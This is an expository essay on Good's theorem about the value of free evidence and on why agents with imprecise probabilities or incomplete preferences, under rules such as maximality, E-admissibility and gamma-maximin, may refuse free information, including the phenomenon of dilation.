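# When agents with incomplete preferences or imprecise probabilities refuse free information

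## Free evidence and Good's theorem

In standard decision theory, an agent has one probability function, which represents how likely she thinks each possibility is, and one utility function, which represents how much she values each outcome. She picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities it might bring, each weighted by its probability. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that such an agent never expects to lose by taking free evidence before she decides. Philosophers call this result Good's theorem.

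The conclusion of Good's theorem does not hold for every agent that philosophers have considered reasonable. Some agents have beliefs too vague for a single probability function and are better represented by a set of functions (a credal set). Others have gaps in their preferences, so that neither of two options is better than the other, and slightly improving one does not make it better. If agents like these foresee their own later choices, they may be allowed to refuse free evidence, and some decision rules require them to, even when ignorance leaves them worse off. People disagree about whether this counts against the agents, the rules, or the conviction that looking never hurts. The dispute also matters in practice, since some researchers have proposed deliberately building AI agents with gaps in their preferences.

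### A bet on two urns

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, explain the ordinary case with a bet. Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y holds ten white ones. Someone tosses a fair coin to pick an urn, then draws a marble from it. The agent may bet on black, gaining 3 units of utility if the marble is black and losing 1 if it is white. If she doesn't know which urn was picked, she has an even chance of each outcome, so the bet has an expected utility of 1. Not betting has a utility of 0, so she bets.

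Suppose she can find out, at no charge, which urn the coin picked. If it was X, she bets and gets 3. If it was Y, she stays out and gets 0. Each happens half the time, so the opportunity is now worth 1.5. The extra 0.5 comes from avoiding the losing bets.

Good's claim concerns what she should expect before she sees the evidence, so looking may not leave her better off. If she learns that the urn is Y, for example, her expectation drops from 1 to 0.

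The size of the gain depends on how far the evidence can shift her probabilities. With eight black marbles and two white in X, and the reverse in Y, the bet is worth 2.2 if the urn is X and −0.2 if it is Y. She still declines it if she learns the urn is Y, so looking raises her expectation from 1 to 1.1. With seven and three instead, the bet is worth 1.8 on X and 0.2 on Y, so she bets either way and looking leaves her expectation at 1.

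### What counts as free

Free evidence is information that the agent can have before a choice without changing the available options or the utility of any outcome. Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that evidence isn't free in this sense if getting it takes time or means losing other opportunities, so Good's theorem doesn't imply that one should read everything on a subject before writing a paper about it. Gathering the evidence must also leave the relevant facts unchanged. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge* (1990), recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. Costello lights the match beforehand to check that it is dry, which uses it up.

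Harder cases involve knowledge that is itself unwelcome. Suppose you are halfway through a novel and a friend offers to reveal how it ends, or she offers to describe the surprise party that your family is planning for you. The offer costs no money and doesn't change the facts, but you would be right to refuse. Bradley and Steele answer that this evidence is not free when modelled properly, because knowing the ending directly changes the utility of reading the book. Schwarz's blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021) turns the example into a choice between books. Someone prefers a crime novel to a biography, but would prefer the biography if a plot summary gave away the villain, so she does better to choose without seeing the summary.

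Schwarz treats this case as a counterexample to the theorem, while Bradley and Steele put it outside the theorem's scope. Much of that difference is a matter of classification. Reading the novel in suspense and reading it knowing the villain are different outcomes, and the summary makes the first unavailable. Schwarz also points out that the reader learns both the plot and that she now knows it, and that the second piece of knowledge is what spoils her enjoyment.

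A genetic test for an untreatable disease can work the same way. Someone who would live for years in dread after a bad result has a good reason not to take it. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth sets such cases aside to consider information only as a help in making choices. The puzzle about imprecise probabilities and incomplete preferences calls for the same restriction, because the agent there fears how she will act on the knowledge but doesn't mind having it.

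### The proof

The agent chooses among several acts, and the evidence has several possible results E₁, E₂, and so on, exactly one of which is true. EU(A) is the expected utility of act A by her present probabilities, and EU(A | E) is its expected utility by the probabilities she would have after learning E.

The first step splits the present value of an act over the possible results. Her present probability for any state is the average of the probabilities she would have for it after each result, so the same goes for expected utilities:

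EU(A) = P(E₁) × EU(A | E₁) + P(E₂) × EU(A | E₂) + …

If she chooses now, she has to pick the same act for every possible result. If A* is the best such act, the value of choosing now is EU(A*).

If she learns first, she can pick a different act after each result. The value of learning is therefore

P(E₁) × (highest EU(A | E₁)) + P(E₂) × (highest EU(A | E₂)) + …

Now compare the two sums term by term. After E₁ the highest value on offer is at least the value of A*, because A* is still one of the acts on offer. After E₂ the same is true, and so on down the line. Every term in the second sum is at least as large as the matching term for A*, so the whole sum is at least EU(A*). In the usual slogan, the average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages. The urn bet shows it in numbers:

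| | Urn X (probability 0.5) | Urn Y (probability 0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best in the column | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

Without learning, the agent's best expected payoff is 1, the larger of the two averages (1 and 0). Learning first raises it to 1.5, the average of the column maxima.

The gain is zero when one act is among the best in every column, as betting is in the seven-and-three version of the urns. Otherwise the gain is strictly positive, provided that each result has a nonzero probability. Relevant evidence can thus be worth nothing if it is never strong enough to change the choice.

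Ahmed and Salow illustrate the inequality with a government that wants to maximize total income in the United States. If it gives each state the tax regime that produces the highest income there, the total is at least as high as under any single national regime, because the government could still choose the national regime for any state.

### Where the theorem came from

Good wrote his three-page note in answer to a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Ayer had in mind a theory on which a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. On that theory, the probability that a horse will win given a little evidence is just as correct as the probability given a lot, so Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet using the second. Good replied that the better-informed bet has the higher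 expected utility.

Good's theorem had several precursors. Good cited textbooks by Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Lindley (1965), and L. J. Savage had proved a version in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had worked out the core of the theorem in the 1920s, on two manuscript pages that Skyrms came across in an archive in 1986.

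The note, published as Ramsey (1990), contains a graph of the value of the best available act against the probability of some proposition. In the urn problem, if q is the probability that the urn is X, the bet is worth 4q − 1 and staying out is worth 0, so the graph is flat at 0 until q = 0.25 and then rises in a straight line to 3. A straight line joining any two points of such a graph never passes below it. Evidence may move q up or down, but the average of its possible new values, weighted by their probabilities, equals its current value. The value of learning therefore lies on a straight line joining two points of the graph, so it is never less than the value of choosing now. At q = 0.5, the graph is at 1 and the line joining its two ends is at 1.5.

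Ramsey concluded that the gain must be positive unless the evidence is irrelevant, which is a stronger condition than the one above. This follows because he assumed a continuous range of acts, so any shift in probability changes which act is best.

### Decision trees and looking ahead

The proof implicitly treats learning and not learning as two options, and calculates the value of each from what the agent would do afterwards. Decision theorists draw such problems as trees, with squares for choice nodes, where the agent decides something, and circles for chance nodes, where an uncertain event is resolved.

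The urn problem has four choice nodes. At node 0, the agent decides whether to learn which urn she has, X or Y. If she declines, she goes to node 1 and is offered the bet without this information. If she accepts, a chance node leads with probability 0.5 to node 2, where she knows that the urn is X, and with probability 0.5 to node 3, where she knows that it is Y. She is offered the same bet at both nodes.

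Backward induction starts with the last choices. She will bet at node 1, which is worth 1, and at node 2, which is worth 3, and she will stay out at node 3, which is worth 0. Given those choices, declining the information at node 0 is worth 1 and learning it is worth 1.5. If she had to pay δ to remain ignorant, declining would be worth 1 − δ, so she would not pay any positive price for ignorance. She should be willing to pay up to 0.5 for the information.

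An agent who reasons like this makes a sophisticated choice. She predicts her later choices and then chooses now among the outcomes those predictions leave attainable. Bradley and Steele illustrate this with Odysseus. He would most like to sail past the sirens unbound, hear them sing, and stay aboard, but he knows that he will jump into the sea if nobody ties him up. A naive chooser would act on the wish and drown. Odysseus, being sophisticated, recognises that he can predict his later behaviour but not control it, so he has himself tied to the mast. Some theorists defend a different policy, resolute choice, in which the agent settles on a whole plan at the start and carries it out even when her later preferences would permit or favour something else. Odysseus cannot use this policy because the song would make him jump regardless of his plan.

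On the sophisticated view, the options at node 0 are just "learn" and "don't learn". She cannot choose a complete plan such as "learn, then bet only if the urn is X" at node 0, because her later self decides whether to bet. The proof still goes through smoothly, and Savage thought the result almost obvious. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes Savage's remark that "the person is free to ignore the observation". But the result also requires her to use the observation in a way she approves of now.

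Ahmed and Salow distinguish making a bet depend on the urn from learning the urn and then choosing. Suppose the agent never learns which urn it is, but can program a computer to place the bet for her depending on the urn. There are four programs. Betting in both cases is worth 1, betting only on X is worth 1.5, betting only on Y is worth −0.5, and never betting is worth 0. Having the computer obviously cannot hurt her, whatever her attitude to risk, because she can still choose a program that ignores the urn. Learning the urn and then choosing leaves the decision to her later self, so it is as good as having the computer only if her later self will do what the best program would have done.

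At node 3, Good's agent compares a bet with no bet using her old probabilities given Y, the same probabilities that made "bet only on X" the best of the four plans. Her later choices therefore match the plan she would make now at every node, so naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers all take the evidence and get the same result.

### What the proof takes for granted

That agreement depends on several conditions. One is conditioning, the rule by which an agent who learns E adopts as her new probability for H her old probability for H given E. This condition can be relaxed considerably. A glimpse in bad light may only make it more likely that a cloth is green, and *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the theorem to uncertain evidence of this sort, using Richard Jeffrey's updating rule. Skyrms went further and dropped nearly all assumptions about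 how the agent's beliefs change. On his account, it is enough that she now regards the coming change as genuine learning, meaning that, supposing she will end up with certain probabilities, she would adopt them today.

She must also be certain that she will update properly and then choose the best act given her new beliefs. Neth shows that even an agent with precise probabilities can be required to refuse evidence if she doubts that she will update properly.

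Good's theorem requires the possible results to form a partition, so that exactly one of them is true and learning it rules out all the others. Ahmed and Salow construct a case in which this fails. An unmarked clock has a single hand that points in one of sixty directions, and a glance narrows the direction down only to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand points at 53, the agent learns that it points at 52, 53 or 54, and so becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even. Suppose she can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar on "even", and the same for "odd". Before looking, she thinks each equally likely and buys neither bet. After looking, she always buys the losing one. She can work this out in advance, so she should not look. The example assumes that someone can receive evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is, which many epistemologists would dispute.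 Ahmed and Salow reply that a supposed platitude should not depend on the outcome of that dispute.

Good's theorem also assumes that neither looking nor acting carries information about the states on which the payoff depends. The best-known case where this fails is Newcomb's problem. An agent may take a closed box alone or take it together with a visible thousand dollars, and a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she foresaw that he would take it alone. An evidential decision theorist, who rates an act by how good the news of its performance would be, takes only the closed box. Skyrms points out that he would refuse a free look inside the box before choosing. Whatever he saw, he would then take both boxes, and being someone who takes both is evidence that the million is not there.

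Other people's responses can also break the condition. Wheeler reports a two-player game devised by Martin Osborne in which a player gets 2 if neither player knows the state of the world, and at most 1.5 if she alone knows it and her opponent is aware that she does. She gets less because her opponent changes his move when he knows she is informed, not because the information itself harms her.

If there are infinitely many possible results, the proof also needs countable additivity. This requires that, for any infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs equal the sum of their separate probabilities. A "fair lottery" over all the whole numbers violates this, since each ticket has probability zero but some ticket is sure to win. With such probabilities, averaging within each column and then across the columns may not return the original average, so the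 first step of the proof can fail. This problem doesn't arise when there are finitely many possible results, as with two urns.

Good's theorem assumes that agents maximise expected utility. Many people would take a 10% chance of five million dollars over an 11% chance of one million, and would also take a certain million over a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. No utility function for money makes both choices maximise expected utility. The payoffs can be assigned to a hundred lottery tickets so that the two problems differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, which is nothing in the first and a million in the second. Someone who learns that her ticket is among the first eleven faces the same choice in both problems, so if she chooses consistently she must go against one of her original preferences. Ahmed and Salow conclude that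 in at least one of the problems she has a reason not to find out whether her ticket is among the first eleven.

The remaining assumptions are a single probability function, which agents with credal sets lack, and a single utility function, which agents with preference gaps lack. The proof uses both when the agent picks the best act in each column of the table. If she has several probability functions, a cell may contain several expected utilities, and betting may be better than staying out on some of them and worse on others. The same can happen if her values have gaps, even if her probabilities are exact. A column may then have no maximum. In that case, she cannot assign a single value to node 2 when she looks ahead from node 0, and being free to ignore the observation does not help her much if she cannot say what she will do after making it.

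## Preference gaps, sets of probabilities and three choice rules

A column has no maximum when the agent prefers neither of two acts and doesn't regard them as equally good. Suppose a graduate has job offers from a museum and a law firm, and after much thought she prefers neither. The firm then raises its offer by £500 a year. If she had been indifferent, she would now prefer the firm, because its offer was exactly as good as the museum's and has become slightly better. But she may well still prefer neither job, in which case she has a preference gap between them.

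The test works because being equally good is transitive. If the museum job were exactly as good as both of the firm's offers, the two offers would be exactly as good as each other, but the graduate prefers the new one. Any raise would break a tie, whereas a preference gap can remain after a small raise, though a big enough one might still win her over.

### Gaps from beliefs and gaps from values

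Uncertainty about the facts can produce a preference gap even if the agent's values are exact. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the example of two defensible reviews of the same evidence. Suppose one review puts the probability that a drug works at 0.25 and the other puts it at 0.75. An agent can have either a bet that pays 1 unit of utility if the drug works, or a sure 0.4. The bet is worth 0.15 less than the sure amount on the first review and 0.35 more on the second. The reviews would still disagree about which option is better if the sure amount were 0.45, or any other amount strictly between 0.25 and 0.75. For an agent whose probability is exactly 0.4, the original options are tied, and any improvement to either one breaks the tie.

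An agent who won't pick one review over the other has a credal set with both probabilities in it. In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) takes such an agent to make a judgement about probabilities only if it holds for every probability function in the set. Someone who thinks a coin favours heads, but has no view on how strongly, has a set of all the functions that give heads a probability above 1/2. Similarly, she prefers one option to another if it has the higher expected utility according to every function in the set, and otherwise she may have a preference gap. Some theorists, including Isaac Levi, also require the set to be convex, so that if it contains 0.25 and 0.75, it contains every probability in between.

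Conflicting values can produce a preference gap even if the probabilities are exact. Suppose the law firm will hire the graduate only if she passes an exam, and she has an 80% chance of passing. One utility function, which weights income heavily, assigns 4 to the museum job and 8 to the firm's. Another assigns them 9 and 5, and both assign 0 to failing the exam. The firm's offer has an expected utility of 6.4 on the first function, compared with 4 for the museum job, and 4 on the second, compared with 9 for the museum job. If she endorses neither function over the other, she has no preference between the offers, and a raise that adds 0.1 to the utility of the firm's job doesn't give her one.

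An agent may have both kinds of gap at once. Decision theorists then represent her by a set of pairs, each with one probability function and one utility function. Bradley and Steele build the set by including one pair for every way of filling the gaps in her preferences that would make her an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Her actual preferences are the ones on which all the pairs agree. *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995) gives axioms under which a set of expected utilities represents incomplete preferences. With two further axioms, a set of probability-utility pairs represents them, and the value of an outcome is almost independent of the state of the world where the agent gets it.

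An agent's preferences can depend on which probabilities are paired with which utilities. Ana and Ben are deciding whether to put on a show or take a sure alternative that both rate at 0.3. Ana gives the show a 0.8 chance of success and rates success at 0.5. Ben gives it a 0.4 chance and rates success at 1. Both rate failure at 0, so the show is worth 0.4 to each of them and both prefer it. But with Ben's probability and Ana's utility, the show is worth only 0.2. An agent represented by just Ana's pair and Ben's pair therefore prefers the show, while one who also admits the crossed pairs has a preference gap. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, admits every combination of a permissible probability with a permissible utility. He acknowledges the serious objection that this rule cannot reproduce exactly the preferences two such people share, but he thinks he can answer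 it. The difficulty doesn't arise if either the probabilities or the utilities are exact.

### Are gaps rational?

Levi, the statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher James Joyce have all defended sets of probabilities. Elga opposes them in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, but describes why they are appealing, which is that some evidence seems too unspecific to justify an exact degree of belief. Levi connects the idea to older critics of Bayesianism, such as John Venn and C. S. Peirce, who thought that one should use probabilities only if one could derive them from known statistical frequencies. He agrees with them that the evidence often fails to single out a number. But the evidence may still rule out some probability functions, so Levi has the agent keep all the functions she has no reason to reject.

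Strict Bayesians, who think an ideally rational agent has one probability function, can accept much of this by saying that the agent has a precise probability but hasn't worked out what it is. Levi calls that imprecision, and reserves "indeterminacy" for an agent who knows her own attitudes and regards more than one function as permissible. (Most of the literature uses "imprecise" for both.) Which choices are permissible depends on the interpretation. Levi considers a gamble G₁ that pays $55 if some hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, a gamble G₂ with the payoffs reversed, and the option R of refusing both. The agent values money linearly and regards every probability from 0 to 1 as permissible. She may then choose R over G₁ and, on another occasion, R over G₂. A strict Bayesian can't make both choices, even if she is unsure of her probability, because R is at least as good as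 G₁ only if the probability is at most 0.45, and at least as good as G₂ only if it is at least 0.55.

An agent who refuses both gambles also gives up a sure $10, since taking both pays that much whether or not the hypothesis is true. Levi reports that Walley worried about this, and replies that an agent who expects both offers should treat them as one decision and accept the pair. If she doesn't expect the second offer when she refuses the first, Levi sees no problem. His reply is less reassuring for a sophisticated chooser who knows about both offers but can't now control how she will respond to the second.

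She at least can't be led into a sure loss by bets she is required to accept. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, call a bet favourable if it is the only admissible option when the alternative is not to bet. Suppose that several favourable bets together lost money in every state. Under any function in the credal set, their total expected utility would be negative, so at least one of them would have negative expected utility. Such a bet can't be favourable under any of the three rules below. The proof doesn't cover bets she is merely permitted to accept.

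### Three rules for choosing

An agent with a credal set needs a rule that turns many expected utilities into a choice. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes 2018) compares six such rules. The debate about free evidence mostly concerns maximality, E-admissibility and gamma-maximin. Let O be the set of options, C the credal set and EUₚ(f) the expected utility of option f under the probability function p.

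Under maximality, which Walley endorses, f is admissible if and only if

there is no g in O such that EUₚ(g) > EUₚ(f) for every p in C.

Under E-admissibility, which is Levi's rule, f is admissible if and only if

there is some p in C such that EUₚ(f) ≥ EUₚ(g) for every g in O.

Under gamma-maximin, f is admissible if and only if

the lowest EUₚ(f) over C ≥ the lowest EUₚ(g) over C, for every g in O.

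If C contains only one function, all three rules reduce to maximising expected utility. An option f is E-admissible if it does at least as well as every rival on a single function in C. It is maximal if, for each rival, it does at least as well on some function in C, which can differ from rival to rival. Every E-admissible option is therefore maximal, but a maximal option need not be E-admissible.

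Schervish and colleagues show the difference with three options, which Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld also use as their Example 15. Option f pays 1 in the first of two states and 0 in the second. Option g pays 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Option h pays 0.4 in both. The agent's probability p for the first state ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. For each p, the expected value of f is p, that of g is 1 − p and that of h is 0.4.

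| | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| g | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| h | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All three options are admissible under maximality because none is better than another over the whole range of p. Option h beats f when p is below 0.4 and beats g when p is above 0.6, while f and g each beat the other on half of the range. Under E-admissibility, f and g are admissible because f is best when p is at least 0.5 and g is best when p is at most 0.5. Option h is inadmissible because the better of f and g is always worth at least 0.5, which is more than h is worth. Gamma-maximin depends only on the last column and selects h.

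So gamma-maximin, which permits the fewest options here, picks the only one that E-admissibility forbids. Bradley and Steele favour maximality partly because it doesn't create a preference where the agent has none. They also regard it as the most permissive rule that anyone could accept, since an agent would be foolish to choose an option when another is better on every probability function in her credal set. Iskandar thinks gamma-maximin suits a regulator who wants a guarantee that holds for every probability compatible with the evidence, but warns that it can be very conservative when the set is wide.

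Levi's case against maximality uses a second version of his gambles, in which each gamble pays $45 or loses $55, so G₁ and G₂ together lose $10 for sure. Refusing both is now best when the probability of the hypothesis is between 0.45 and 0.55, and it is E-admissible. In the first version it was never best. Maximality permits all three options in both versions, because the agent finds every pair of them incomparable. Levi concludes that maximality ignores information about how much better or worse the options are. He also thinks that an agent in doubt between several probability functions should not choose an option that is not best under any of them.

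A defender of maximality can reply that under E-admissibility, whether an option is permissible depends on what else is available. Both options are E-admissible in a choice between f and h, and in a choice between g and h, but h is inadmissible when all three are available. The effect is stronger if the agent breaks ties among E-admissible options by choosing the one with the highest minimum expected utility, as Levi allows but doesn't require. She must then choose h when the only alternative is f, but must not choose it when g is also available. Levi accepts this as a natural result of having no overall ranking.

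Maximality and E-admissibility extend to several utility functions if each p is replaced with a probability-utility pair. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, define choice with such pairs from the start. Gamma-maximin is harder to extend. A utility function has no natural zero or unit, so doubling every number in one of the graduate's two functions would not change what it recommends, but could change which function gives a job its lowest expected utility. Gamma-maximin therefore needs a way to compare the scales. The other two rules don't, because they only compare options within a single pair.

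### When the options can be mixed

The disagreement between maximality and E-admissibility depends on which options the agent has. Suppose she can also toss a fair coin and choose f on heads and g on tails. This mixture is worth 0.5 for every p, so it beats h throughout the credal set. Maximality then rules out h too, and gamma-maximin ranks the mixture above h.

This holds more generally. If h is not E-admissible, then for each p some option beats it. The best option's margin over h varies with p, and in the example it is smallest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.1. By the minimax theorem from game theory, a single mixture of the options beats h by at least this smallest margin at every p. So if the agent can choose any mixture of her options, any option that fails E-admissibility also fails maximality.

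The argument requires two conditions, which Schervish and colleagues take from a theorem of Walley's. The set of options must be convex (it includes every mixture of its options), and the credal set must be both convex and closed (it includes its boundary). Bradley and Steele cite Schervish and colleagues for the claim that the two rules ordinarily agree when the sets of probabilities and utilities are closed and convex, but omit the condition on options. The example of f, g and h shows that this condition is needed, because the rules disagree there even though the range from 0.25 to 0.75 is closed and convex.

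Schervish and colleagues also show that the rules agree for an open credal set, one that contains none of its boundary, if the options are all the mixtures of a finite list. Agreement can fail if the set contains only part of its boundary. In their example, the options pay (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), (1, 0, 0) and (−1.8, 1.2, 0.2) across three states. The credal set lacks the point at which the states have probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, where all three options are worth exactly 0.2. Everywhere in the set, one of the first two options is better than the third, but no single mixture of them is better throughout, because the margin shrinks to zero near the missing point. The third option is therefore maximal but not E-admissible. Adding the missing point makes it E-admissible and doesn't change which options are maximal. Few practical decisions will depend on a missing point, but the example shows that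 even with mixtures, comparing options two at a time doesn't always determine which are E-admissible.

Gamma-maximin needs a closed set for a more basic reason. If p can take any value above 0.4 and up to 0.75, f is better than h on every function in the set. But the values of f get arbitrarily close to 0.4, so both options have a greatest lower bound of 0.4, and gamma-maximin treats them as tied.

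Writers disagree about whether mixtures are available. Walley thought it reasonable to assume that they are. Levi replies that they are the exception, and that if every mixture were always available, no one could ever face a choice between just two things. Iskandar allows only mixtures that someone has listed as options, because health services often can't randomise between treatments. An agent with a coin can mix betting and not betting by letting a toss decide, but she has to be willing to abide by the result, even though she may find both actions permissible after the coin lands.

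### Giving up completeness or giving up independence

Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Agents who use maximality or E-admissibility can have incomplete preferences. An agent who uses gamma-maximin ranks all her options by their lowest expected utility, so she has no preference gaps even though her beliefs are imprecise. Her ranking of any two options doesn't depend on what else is available.

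She gives up the independence axiom instead. Under this axiom, an agent who prefers one option to another should still prefer it after mixing each of them, in the same proportions, with a third option. In the example, gamma-maximin ranks h above f because h's lowest expected value is 0.4 and f's is 0.25. Now suppose that a fair coin decides whether she gets g, and she chooses what she gets otherwise. If she chooses h, the gamble is worth 0.7 − 0.5p, which is lowest at p = 0.75, where it is 0.325. If she chooses f, the gamble is worth 0.5 for every p, because g pays in the state where f pays nothing. She therefore chooses f, although she prefers h to f when there is no chance of g.

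Under maximality and E-admissibility this reversal can't happen. For any one probability function, mixing both options half and half with g halves the difference between their expected utilities. Each function therefore favours the same option as before, so mixing can't create or remove agreement among the functions. A mixture of two E-inadmissible options is also E-inadmissible when added to the menu.

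The lottery choices that led Ahmed and Salow to recommend not looking at one's ticket also violate independence, even though the probabilities are exact. Schervish and colleagues note that rankings without independence lead to incoherence in some sequences of decisions, where an agent's preference between two options can depend on whether she considers them before or after a chance event. Gamma-maximin gives an agent a number for each later choice, but maximality and E-admissibility may leave several acts admissible. Iskandar points out that an agent who uses either of these two rules then needs some further convention before she can put a single value on information.

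## Dilation: evidence that makes probabilities less exact

An agent who looks before she chooses must update her beliefs before she can apply a choice rule. With a credal set, the standard method is generalised conditioning. She conditions every probability function in the set on what she has learned, and the results make up her new set. If C is her credal set and she learns E, her probabilities for a hypothesis H become

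{p(H | E) : p in C and p(E) > 0}.

Functions that gave E no chance drop out, because they define no probability for H given E.

Evidence often narrows the range of probabilities. Suppose again that one review puts the probability that a drug works at 0.25 and another puts it at 0.75. A trial has an 80% chance of giving the right answer, whether or not the drug works. A positive result raises the two probabilities to about 0.57 and 0.92, and a negative one lowers them to about 0.08 and 0.43. Either way, the gap shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.35.

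But the range can also widen, and sometimes it widens whatever the agent learns. This is dilation. An observation dilates H if, for every possible result E,

lowest p(H | E) < lowest p(H) and highest p(H | E) > highest p(H),

where the lowest and highest values are taken over the credal set. (Some authors call this strict dilation and use the plain word for weaker versions.) It can't happen to an agent with one probability function, since her probability for H is a single number before and after. The discovery grew out of Good's theorem. According to Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation* (2014), Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld noticed the effect when they were responding to Good's 1967 note, and it first appeared in print in Good's reply to them in 1974.

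### Urns with unknown contents

Bradley and Steele give an example with two urns, X and Y, that hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how the colours are split between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to pick an urn and draws a marble from it.

If X holds k black marbles, Y holds 10 − k. So for any k,

p(black) = ½ × k/10 + ½ × (10 − k)/10 = ½.

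Her probability for black is therefore exactly 0.5, however little she knows about the split. If she learns that the urn is X, the probability becomes k/10, and if she learns that it is Y, it becomes (10 − k)/10. Either value could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Black marbles in X | p(black) before | p(black) if urn X | p(black) if urn Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
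| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

If credal sets must be convex, as Levi holds, the range also includes the values between the tenths, so it is the whole interval [0, 1], but this doesn't affect the example.

*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) gives an example with the same structure from a clinical trial. Two patients, Oreta and Tang, enter a trial in which one of them, chosen at random, will get treatment I and the other treatment II. Before the assignment, the probability that Oreta will improve more than Tang is 1/2 by symmetry. Once we learn who got which treatment, the probability depends on which treatment is better for which patient. If we know nothing about that, it could be anything from 0 to 1.

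### Paying not to know which urn

Bradley and Steele add the familiar bet on black, which wins 3 or loses 1. If black has probability q, the bet is worth 4q − 1. Staying out is worth 0. Before the agent learns which urn it is, q is 0.5, so the bet is worth exactly 1. Afterwards, whichever urn it is, the bet's value ranges from −1 to 3.

Suppose the agent follows gamma-maximin and can pay a fee δ to avoid learning which urn the coin picked. She reasons backwards from the later choice. If she learns the urn, whichever it is, betting will have a lowest expected value of −1 and staying out will have a value of 0, so she will stay out. Learning the urn is therefore worth 0 to her now. If she pays the fee, she will bet, which is worth 1 − δ. So she will pay any fee below 1 to avoid learning the urn.

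Good's proof begins by writing the present value of an act as a probability-weighted average of its values given each possible result, and this still works for each probability function taken separately. If X holds three black marbles, for example, the bet is worth 0.2 on X and 1.8 on Y, which average to 1. But gamma-maximin uses only the lowest values. These are −1 on X and −1 on Y, which average to −1, although the bet's lowest value beforehand is 1. The bet is worth −1 on X only if X holds no black marbles, and −1 on Y only if X holds all of them. These can't both be true, but the agent will act on the first if she learns that the urn is X and on the second if she learns that it is Y.

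She also gives up a plan that maximizes expected value on every function in her credal set. Betting whichever urn it turns out to be is worth 1 at the outset, for every split of the marbles, and requires no fee. She pays the fee because she can predict that she won't carry out that plan.

Dilation doesn't always make her willing to pay to avoid learning. Suppose she knows that each urn holds at least three black marbles. Learning the urn still dilates her probability for black from 0.5 to a range of 0.3 to 0.7, but the bet's lowest value is now 0.2. She will bet whether or not she learns the urn, so she would pay nothing to avoid learning it. If she knows only that each urn holds at least two black marbles, the lowest value is −0.2, and she is again willing to pay any fee below 1. This difference of one marble raises what she would pay from nothing to almost the full value of the bet.

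### The painted coin

In 2010 the philosopher Roger White published a puzzle in which the same thing happens without a bet. You have no idea whether some proposition A is true, but a friend knows. He paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell heads from tails, then writes "A" on one side and "not A" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He tosses the coin and it lands with "A" facing up. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

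Let a be your probability for A. "A" faces up if A is true and the coin lands heads, or if A is false and it lands tails. Since the toss is fair and doesn't depend on A,

p("A" up) = ½a + ½(1 − a) = ½

p(heads and "A" up) = ½a

p(heads | "A" up) = ½a ÷ ½ = a.

So your probability for heads, which was exactly 1/2, has become a, your probability for A. If "not A" had faced up, it would have become 1 − a. If a ranges from 0 to 1 across your credal set, your probability for heads after the toss also ranges from 0 to 1, whichever side you see. Your probability for A doesn't change, since p(A | "A" up) is also a.

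### When dilation can happen

Dilation depends on the agent being unsure how a result E and a hypothesis H are connected. Under a given probability function p, E counts for H if p(H | E) > p(H), counts against H if p(H | E) < p(H), and is independent of H if the two are equal. In the urn case, "the urn is X" counts for black under the functions on which X holds more than five black marbles, and against black under those on which it holds fewer than five.

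Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, proved that dilation requires this sort of disagreement. If an observation dilates H, then every result E must lower the probability of H on any function in the credal set that makes H least probable given E, and raise it on any function that makes H most probable given E. If the set is also closed and convex, it must include a function on which E and H are independent.

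These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Seidenfeld and Wasserman also found a sufficient condition, which is simplest when H starts with an exact probability, as in both examples. In that case, an observation dilates H if every possible result raises the probability of H under one function in the set and lowers it under another. If there are only two possible results, checking one is enough, because if one result raises the probability of H under a function, the other lowers it under that function.

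So if every function in the set treats H as independent of every result, the observation can't dilate H. For example, if the agent bets on a separate toss of a fair coin, which she knows has nothing to do with the urns, learning which urn was picked leaves her probability for heads at 0.5. Dilation requires ignorance about how the evidence bears on the hypothesis. Pedersen and Wheeler emphasise this because many discussions present dilation as though an obviously irrelevant fact could make a well-founded probability less exact.

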